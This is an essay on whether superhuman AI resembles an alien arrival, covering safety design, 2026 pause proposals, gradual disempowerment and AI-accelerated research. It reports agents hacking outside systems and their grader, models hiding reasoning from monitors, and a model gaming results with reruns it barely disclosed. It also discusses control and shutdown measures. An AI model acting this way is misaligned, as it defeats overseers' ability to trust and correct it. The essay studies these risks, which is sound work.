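Russell made this point himself in *Human Compatible*, before he described the aliens' notice. He wrote that "AI, unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say", and thought this was perhaps the most important difference.

Eight pages later, however, he writes that the march towards superhuman intelligence seems "unstoppable". The two remarks conflict only if having a say includes being able to stop it. The next heading is "Can We Fix It?", and Russell wants to fix the design of the machines. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the problem with this in 1960, after a program had learned to play draughts far better than the man who wrote it. If people can't effectively interfere with such a machine, Wiener wrote, they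 had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

In 2019 Russell accepted that people could shape AI but mostly gave up on stopping it. In terms of the analogy, humanity couldn't stop the aliens from coming but could still choose which ones came.

### The spaceship that has already landed

Russell used the alien analogy again in July 2024, this time against people who were already preparing. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) told a meeting of AI safety researchers that the phrase "making AI safe" was a conceptual trap, because it implies that somebody hands researchers an AI system which they must then make safe. He called this hopeless, because it would be like finding that an alien spaceship has landed and having to make its contents, whatever they are, safe for humanity.

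In Russell's imagined email exchange, the aliens are still decades away and humanity's mistake is to ignore them, whereas in the 2024 version the ship has already landed and the mistake is to start work on it only now. Russell's listeners were paying attention, but he complained that they had taken the analogy too literally and were treating something their own colleagues had built as if it had come from space.

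Russell wanted AI developers to build systems that are "safe by construction", so that safety follows from the design instead of being discovered through testing. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear power stations come much closer to this than AI developers do. Russell said the field of AI currently resembled "avant-garde cookery theater".

Russell illustrated the difference with a parable about aviation. Suppose that after the Wright brothers' first flights, the industry had abandoned aeroplanes and bred larger and larger birds instead. Once the birds had wingspans of 150 or 200 feet, they could carry passengers, but in tests they kept eating them or dropping them in the ocean. The regulator told the breeders to come back when they could prove the birds were safe, so the breeders lobbied Congress to abolish the rule. AI companies similarly argue that they couldn't comply with a law requiring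 high confidence in the safety of their systems. Russell replied that this difficulty comes from the technology they chose and is not the human race's problem.

The advice has changed a great deal since 2014. People who knew aliens were coming could only prepare for their arrival, by studying them, building defences or planning a welcome. In 2024, Russell advised building a different kind of AI. That is possible only because people build AI, which is the difference from aliens that critics cite as a reason to worry less.

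### What Russell would build instead

Russell's main proposal is what he calls an assistance game, a mathematical problem with at least one person and one machine as players. The machine has to act in the person's interests but doesn't know exactly what those are. He expects such a machine to defer to people, leave alone any part of the world it isn't sure they want changed, and accept being switched off.

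A small example with invented numbers shows why it would accept this. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its user and a 40% chance that the plan would cost the user 10 points. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If it lets the user decide, a user who knows what they want will approve the plan when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad. That is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the machine does best by leaving the off switch in the user's hands. In general, if *U* is the uncertain value of the plan to the user, then

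E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the machine's expected value from letting the user choose, and the right side is the highest expected value it can get by choosing for itself.

The result depends on the user choosing well. If the user makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the machine does better by going ahead without asking once *e* exceeds 40%. If the machine is 90% sure that the plan is good, it stops deferring once the user is wrong more than 10% of the time. A superhuman machine would often be justifiably surer than its users, so this reason for deferring is weakest in the machines that people most need to control. Russell acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how to handle people's irrationality. They also have to stop a machine from satisfying people's preferences by manipulating them.

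Russell also suggested that developers could assemble AI from parts they understand, in ways they understand, so that they can analyse the whole system. Or they could build what he calls formal oracles, whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. Such an oracle can only derive the true consequences of what people tell it, so it can't lie to them. He thought oracles might offer a third option if humanity ever had to choose between shutting AI down and continuing towards disaster.

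For systems that developers build in other ways, he wanted "red lines", a short list of plainly unacceptable acts, such as a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that a system wouldn't do these things. To deal with developers who ignored the law, he wanted computer chips that would run only software carrying a proof of its own safety, which the chips could check independently.

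Most of this didn't exist in 2024. Russell's best example of progress was an assistant in the video game *Minecraft* that works out what a player is building and helps, and he said it would be some time before he could tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these. He also thought that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might be a detour on the way to AGI. Since then, the companies have developed these models much further. His argument that people could build something else is sound in principle, but a safe design won't protect anyone if the most capable systems don't use it.

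### Built but not understood

In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed" (Pachocki, 2026). Developers study the finished system much as neuroscientists study a brain. He called OpenAI's large training runs experiments and said that the results sometimes surprise the people running them. Pachocki, who runs these experiments, was making much the same point that Soares had made earlier as a critic of the companies.

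He described two ways in which developers shape a model's values. They can reward good behaviour during training, but that behaviour may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. Or they can build on the well-behaved characters a model has already absorbed from human writing, but if they then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. Either method may also leave a model with drives that nobody chose.

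Developers can inspect a model in ways that nobody could inspect an alien. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's staff monitor it for signs of bad intentions. They try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, since that could teach the model to hide things. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

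An incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed how incomplete the shaping was. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei described a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems without being asked to and trying to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he added that similar though less severe incidents had happened there too. Pachocki noted that the agents obeyed one limit, against tricking people into helping them, but ignored others. Russell gave breaking into other people's computers as one example of a line so clear that developers should be able to prove their systems would never cross it.

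OpenAI has since moved some way towards Russell's standard without claiming to meet it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing certain major training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that new complexity at each level of capability would make it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, the two industries Russell had held up as models.

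People can therefore shape AI, and they are getting better at it. Pachocki says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he also warns that progress on alignment may not keep ahead of progress on intelligence. People's influence over AI is a good reason to expect more from preparing for it than from preparing for aliens. But they can't yet rely on that influence, so it isn't a reason not to prepare.

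### Nobody makes money from an alien fleet

Russell estimated in his 2024 talk that AGI would be worth at least $15,000 trillion. At an interest rate of 5%, that sum would provide a permanent income of $750 trillion a year, nearly seven times the world's economic output in 2024. He compared this value to a magnetic force from the future that pulls harder with every step towards it, making it harder to stop or change direction.

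Enormous investments can look cheap at this figure, since a company with a 1% chance of capturing 1% of that value could justify spending $1.5 trillion. This calculation overstates the company's expected return, because competition would pass much of the value on to customers, and an AI that escaped control might leave no customers. But the company's owners would bear only a small part of the loss if an AI escaped control, so the company can find a gamble worthwhile even when it would be a terrible one for humanity.

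Competition makes restraint even harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that American AI developers increasingly agreed that they might soon need to slow down, but that none could risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Racing lets an AI company take the lead if its rivals slow down and keeps it from falling behind if they don't.

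Suppose that five companies could each build superhuman AI, and that each has an independent 80% chance of holding off for a year. The chance that all five hold off is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In reality, their choices would affect one another. A binding agreement or a frightening accident could hold all five back, and if one company started building, the others could follow.

People could collectively decline to build superhuman AI, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because no single company can decline on behalf of the rest. In Russell's joke, the aliens email humanity care of the UN, as if humanity were one person, and humanity would have to act with that kind of unity to decide not to build AI.

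Scientists have come close to halting a line of research worldwide, though on a small scale. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied until the following February, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. But those biologists were giving up only a few months of research, and no company was yet selling products made this way.

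### Attempts to slow down in 2026

AI researchers first made a similar request on a large scale in March 2023, when prominent figures signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Axios later wrote that the letter got wide news coverage but led to no pause. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, incorporated his own AI company that month. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes the extra time would be far more useful with today's models.

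*Pacing the Frontier*, a later letter published on 28 July 2026, was signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. Amodei and Pachocki were among them, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the work, and that the world lacked the tools to pace it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

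They wanted a way to slow or stop AI development to be available, but they were not yet asking anyone to use it. In 2016, Harris had compared AI development to a train with no brake. Ten years later, many of the people developing AI agreed that there was no way to stop it, but unlike him, they thought one could be created.

In September the companies went further. Amodei's essay called for slower progress, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Outside evaluators can find out whether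 a company is keeping its promises, but giving them access doesn't by itself slow development. The two steps that would slow it need other companies or governments to agree.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

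OpenAI's eleven-day pause is the clearest evidence from 2026 that builders have a power nobody would have over aliens, since no one could halt an approaching fleet while engineers repaired the defences. It also shows how little of that power one company can use. The pause was long enough to fix a containment system, but not to solve alignment. It followed an incident, OpenAI decided when to end it, and no other company had to join in. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage.

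### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it and how societies govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI's role in improving itself, and a controlled pace of development.

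The most concrete limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. If companies produced a new generation every six months, and the wait came on top of that, six generations would take 12 to 18 months longer, close to the "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The gain would be smaller if companies used the wait to get ahead with other work, or if developers outside the law didn't wait at all.

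Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI made a similar conditional promise on 30 November. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, but the promise means little so far because they didn't say where the first limit should be or what evidence would allow a company to pass it.

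The proposals drew criticism from opposite directions. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had responded to the September essay by agreeing that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but denying that the industry could police itself. In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

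The companies' requests for rules that bind everybody are poor evidence of their motives, because a company would make them whether it wanted to shut out competitors or sincerely wanted to slow down but was caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The details of the rules are better evidence. Rules that are easy for a rich company to follow but ruinous for a small one would support Sacks, while a government power to halt the largest training runs would mainly restrict the companies asking for it. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because sincerity doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a training run.

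Governments have that power but have been slow to use it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and in early December the companies were still asking for regulation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day. So far the only delays have been short pauses at single companies, and longer, shared pauses have only been proposed.

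### Who is responsible

The companies that build AI and the executives who approve each training run can be named, whereas nobody on Earth would be to blame for an alien fleet or could be made to prove it safe. This difference affects who should pay for preparation and who should bear the burden of proof. Russell's red lines would make developers prove that their systems are safe, as drug companies must for their medicines, instead of leaving the public to prove that they are dangerous.

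AI builders often reply that somebody worse would build it if they didn't. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it was founded on the bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better for companies that focus on safety to be among the leaders. If that is right, one company's refusal might achieve very little, but a company that goes ahead is still responsible for what it builds. Similarly, a driver who joins a street race is responsible for hitting a pedestrian, even if the race would have happened without him.

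Amodei claims that Anthropic's presence makes the race safer, which is a stronger claim than the driver could make. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger, and Anthropic has a very large financial incentive to judge its own effect generously.

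Authorship may also become less clear as AI does more of the building. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents were handling a growing share of OpenAI's research. The company stressed that people still set the priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Pachocki expects future systems to increasingly drive their own development. If a machine designs its successor, people will have less control over the result than the objection assumes, but they will be just as responsible for it because they will have chosen to hand over the work.

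People are responsible for AI in a way they wouldn't be for an alien arrival, but this difference strengthens the case for preparing. Someone who thinks humanity should prepare for a danger that nobody caused can hardly think it should do less about one that people are causing. People can also refuse to build AI, an option they wouldn't have with the aliens. The difference would support doing less only if we could trust the builders to stop in time, and in 2026 many of them said they couldn't do that without help.

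### Whether "arrival" makes AI sound inevitable

The alien analogy treats AI as something that arrives, a word people use for a storm or a guest but not for a bridge they are building themselves. Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* of the "anticipated arrival" of superintelligent AI, and Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes him calling that arrival "inherently unpredictable". Both phrases make sense for a scientific breakthrough, which nobody can schedule, but they leave out the people who decide every year whether to spend more money on looking for it.

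Karpf rejects the implication and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks new technologies develop where the money is, and that laws can change where that is. Believing that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. If every company builds AI because it expects the others to, each gives the others a reason to build it. Harris wanted his audience to take safety seriously when he told them that the train had no brake, but a listener could just as well conclude that trying to slow it down was pointless.

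If superhuman AI is physically possible and worth so much money, it may be close to inevitable that some country will eventually build it. That doesn't mean anyone must build it in the next ten years, or by growing systems that nobody fully understands. Pachocki, who is as close to the work as anyone, wrote that self-improving AI is where the current path leads and that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed".

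Still, "arrival" accurately describes most people's experience. Russell's "we have some say" is true of humanity as a whole, but a retired person in the audience at Dulwich had about as much influence over a training run in California as over an alien spaceship. For anyone outside the companies and a few governments, superhuman AI would come from elsewhere, on a date that other people chose. But the word "arrival" obscures the fact that those people can be identified and contacted.

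An accurate version of Russell's email would therefore come from several companies on Earth. They would write that they were building the superior civilisation themselves, couldn't yet promise what it would want, and would slow down if somebody made their rivals do the same. An out-of-office reply would be harder to excuse than it was to the original email, because the companies would be asking someone to intervene.

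## The objection that AI arrives gradually

Nobody on Earth would have any experience with aliens before the day their fleet landed, whereas AI has come as a series of products. People use each one and discover its faults, and developers correct some of them before releasing the next. Someone who expects this to continue can agree that superhuman AI would be dangerous if it arrived tomorrow and still think the alien message is a poor guide to preparing for it.

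The objection is strongest when it emphasizes that people can learn from gradual progress. They learn something from each system about the next, slightly more capable one, so they never have to prepare for something completely unknown. When models broke into outside computers during tests in 2026, developers could study what had gone wrong and change how they ran the tests. Aliens would be unlikely to send a less capable group first for people to learn from. Courts, employers and regulators can also adjust their rules with each generation of AI. If the change takes decades, no single moment decides everything, because people can correct their mistakes from one year to the next.

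Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI "takeoff". In a fast takeoff, lasting days or months, superhuman AI would arrive almost as suddenly as an alien fleet. In a slow one, lasting years or decades, people would live alongside many intermediate systems, as Barnett expects. The objection holds only if takeoff is slow as well as gradual, because AI could pass through every intermediate level and still become far superhuman before anyone had time to react.

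### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view furthest, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI will have small effects. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat it. They contrast their view with visions of AI as "akin to a separate species", which is how the alien analogy presents it.

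*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from its use. The table gives the stages and examples from Narayanan's slide presentation of the same name.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the products | People creating simple apps with AI |
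| Adaptation | Organisations and society change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation |

Inventions can come quickly, but adoption and adaptation depend on how fast people and institutions change. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Similarly, a hospital that buys a diagnostic AI has to retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

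In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added in a newsletter essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, even historians looking back won't be able to name a day that corresponds to the aliens' landing. In a companion guide that September, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Tests of AI on office work support this objection. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. The two best models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard Epoch expects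 of an employee. Models look more impressive on ordinary benchmarks partly because those favour tasks that are easy to grade, so a model that tops a benchmark may still be unable to replace an employee.

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to prepare. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their advice as reducing uncertainty and building resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because these would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The blogger thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but replies that a technology whose effects are gradual at first can still change human life more than any other has.

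How much slow adoption helps depends on whether the danger comes from adoption or from invention. Slow adoption protects people from a diagnostic AI that gives bad advice, because hospitals take years to rely on it. It gives much less protection against a system that is dangerous as soon as its developer runs it. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July 2026, and the attack did not depend on hospitals adopting them. The companies that invent AI are also its most eager users, and they have few of a hospital's reasons for delay.

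Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a capable system isn't necessarily powerful, because people decide what it may do. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. This is reasonable as long as the supervisors can keep up with the systems they oversee.

### No date to organise around

An announced arrival gives governments a date to work towards, which they are used to doing. Officials knew the day on which the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth, so they could calculate when a spacecraft would have to launch. Gradual change provides no such date, and each step makes the one before it seem ordinary. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed the same problem among his colleagues. Each generation treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated how far the stocks had declined.

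In 2014 many people would have said to start worrying when a machine wrote most of the code at an AI company. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic used the occasion to ask for a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide, but nobody had agreed beforehand that 80%, or any other figure, should trigger a response.

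Without an arrival date, developers can choose a level of ability in advance and promise to act when a model reaches it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell when a model crosses one. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI, agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It published this view nearly four months later, on 5 November. The astronomers' threshold was a probability that anyone with the orbital data could calculate. Anthropic's depends on judgement, and the company has a reason to conclude that its models haven't crossed it, because it would have to act if they had.

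### Losing control by degrees

Slow change can also be dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any single breakthrough in AI or any openly hostile system.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. People can vote, sue and take their business elsewhere, but institutions also need them to do the work. Employers need workers, who can strike or quit, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. This gives ordinary people some power even where the law gives them little.

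Suppose AI does more and more of the work, better and more cheaply than people. A company that replaces its staff can undercut one that doesn't, and a government that lets AI plan its defences may outmanoeuvre a rival that waits for a committee to decide. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. But after enough of them, employers no longer fear strikes, and the government collects most of its revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, while news and entertainment written by AI can persuade people that the arrangement is natural. People may still vote, but they have fewer ways to make anyone respect the result.

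*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this path, in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. It says much of the remedy lies in how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. Alignment alone wouldn't prevent this outcome, since an AI that does what its owner intends can still make everybody else unnecessary.

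Oil is a partial precedent. Some governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. Norway, however, was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. If the comparison holds, institutions that are in place before the money arrives can survive it.

The mechanism could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, points out that both combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. Disempowerment could itself interrupt progress, because people who lose their jobs may stop buying things, riot, or elect a government that bans the machines. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI companies might come to sell mainly to one another and to states, but nobody has shown that an economy can work that way for long. The scenario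 is therefore only a possibility. It still undermines the claim that people can always correct their mistakes later, because it describes them losing the power to do so.

### When slow progress speeds up

Progress that has been slow may not stay slow, because AI can help to build its successors. Suppose that every generation of AI improves on the last by the same amount, that the first takes 12 months to develop, and that each one speeds up research so much that the next takes only 80% as long. The time needed for *n* generations, in months, is

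12 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) / (1 − 0.8) = 60 × (1 − 0.8^*n*).

Seven generations appear in the first four years and an unlimited number in the fifth. The process therefore ends in something like a sudden alien arrival, even though no step is larger than the one before it.

Real development would hit limits, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take. Improvements may also become harder to find. If the difficulty grows as fast as AI speeds up the search, each generation still takes 12 months.

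Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI already does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the effort as a way to let the public see inside AI companies, and Campbell (2026) reported the main result that September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The share of work Claude led rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

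The rating of Claude's importance also came from Claude itself. And the 26% is a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began writing code faster than people could review it.

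METR produced the best outside estimate of the gain in speed, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration.

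Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. So readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

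*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, the model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

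The models now reach good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a previously unpublished component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the test may leave little room for invention. It also gives quick, reliable scores, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

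*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that did require invention. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips that run AI, and asked them to devise a new way of improving a trained model. Neither had seen the target, a recent method by human researchers in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

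Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its final report barely mentioned the reruns. A company relying on such reports would have to check every result, which would take up much of the time it had saved. Two newer models had probably learned the human method from their training data, and still couldn't fully match it. The test covers only one invention, though, and developers have since replaced both of the original models.

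These results are fairly consistent. AI speeds up research when somebody has defined the goal and can score the attempts, but it is much weaker at finding new ideas and judging honestly whether they work. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong and colleagues, supports this. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, and found that the models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

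AI is already accelerating AI research, but nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress, the chance of a runaway speed-up from better choice of experiments alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Even so, a plan that relies on a slow takeoff now depends on AI remaining weak at inventing new methods, which it may not.

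### Lessons from weaker systems

Learning from each AI system helps only if the lessons apply to the next one, and the most important lesson, how to correct an AI, may not. People have learned it only from systems too weak to prevent correction. That experience would be no guide to the first system able to resist, and tests on weaker systems could not fully show how it would behave.

If AI improves gradually, the system just before the first superhuman one would be only slightly weaker. How far researchers would have to extrapolate from it depends on how much AI improves while they study it. Suppose a safety study takes a year. If the relevant ability doubles every 14 months, it grows about 1.8-fold in that time, and the findings probably still apply. If it doubles every three months, as TasteVal measured for one narrow ability, it grows 16-fold. That rate shouldn't be applied to AI as a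 whole, but it shows how quickly gradual progress can make research out of date.

Testers are already struggling to measure new models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview can work for "at least" 16 hours, because that was near the upper limit of what its existing tasks could measure. By November, METR's researchers had published a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

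AI could help safety researchers keep up, but it may help them less than it helps other researchers, because safety work often lacks the quick, clear score that makes AI so useful for improving performance. Even experts disagree about which safety experiments are worth running. Anthropic built a set of 92 comparisons between proposed experiments, based on experienced researchers' preferences. Although it looked for cases on which people agree, it estimates that human researchers pick the proposal marked as better only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

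### Scouts and employees

The alien story can be adapted to gradual arrival. Suppose a small ship lands without any advance message. It carries a scout that is brilliant at some things and hopeless at others, and that offers mathematics and medicines in exchange for electricity. A more capable scout lands a few months later, and the landings continue. Trade makes many people rich, and most people look forward to the next ship. But nobody knows how capable the scouts will become, or what they will want when they no longer need to trade.

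To prepare for the scouts, governments would use each landing to set terms for the next. They would decide in advance what a new scout must demonstrate before it may leave the landing site, and which discoveries would stop the trade. They would need to do this early, since every shipload of goods would give more people a reason to oppose the rules. They would also need inspectors who could finish examining one scout before the next arrived, and a way to delay the next landing if the inspectors needed more time. Aliens might ignore a request to wait, but AI companies can agree to one, and Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days between generations would provide such a delay.

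In another version of the analogy, the aliens already have jobs everywhere by the time anyone asks about their aims. They keep accounts, write software, teach children and draft ministers' speeches, and they have always been polite. Hinton's remark that the aliens have landed and speak very good English fits this version.

It would be too late to set terms of entry for these visitors, and sending them home might force hospitals to close. Preparation would mean making sure people could still manage without them. Hospitals and power companies would keep some staff who could do essential work unaided, and would have them practise it. Laws would reserve certain jobs, such as commanding weapons and vetting visitors, for people. Citizens would also need incomes and legal powers that didn't depend on their being useful. This is the main remedy for the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues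 describe.

The analogy fits late 2026 better with scouts. New models arrive every few months with uneven but growing abilities, and people find them useful enough to keep buying. None of the six models Hong tested was good enough to be an ordinary employee at Epoch. Many people have also asked about the models' aims, though nobody can fully check the answers.

But AI agents, the aliens in the analogy, already work inside the AI companies. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 working days by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents' total was still below the people's. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's, but someone still has to supervise it. In August Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic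 monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, IT之家 reports. Another system flags around 100,000 conversations a week, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. Most of the flagged conversations may be harmless, but at Anthropic machines already do most of the supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do.

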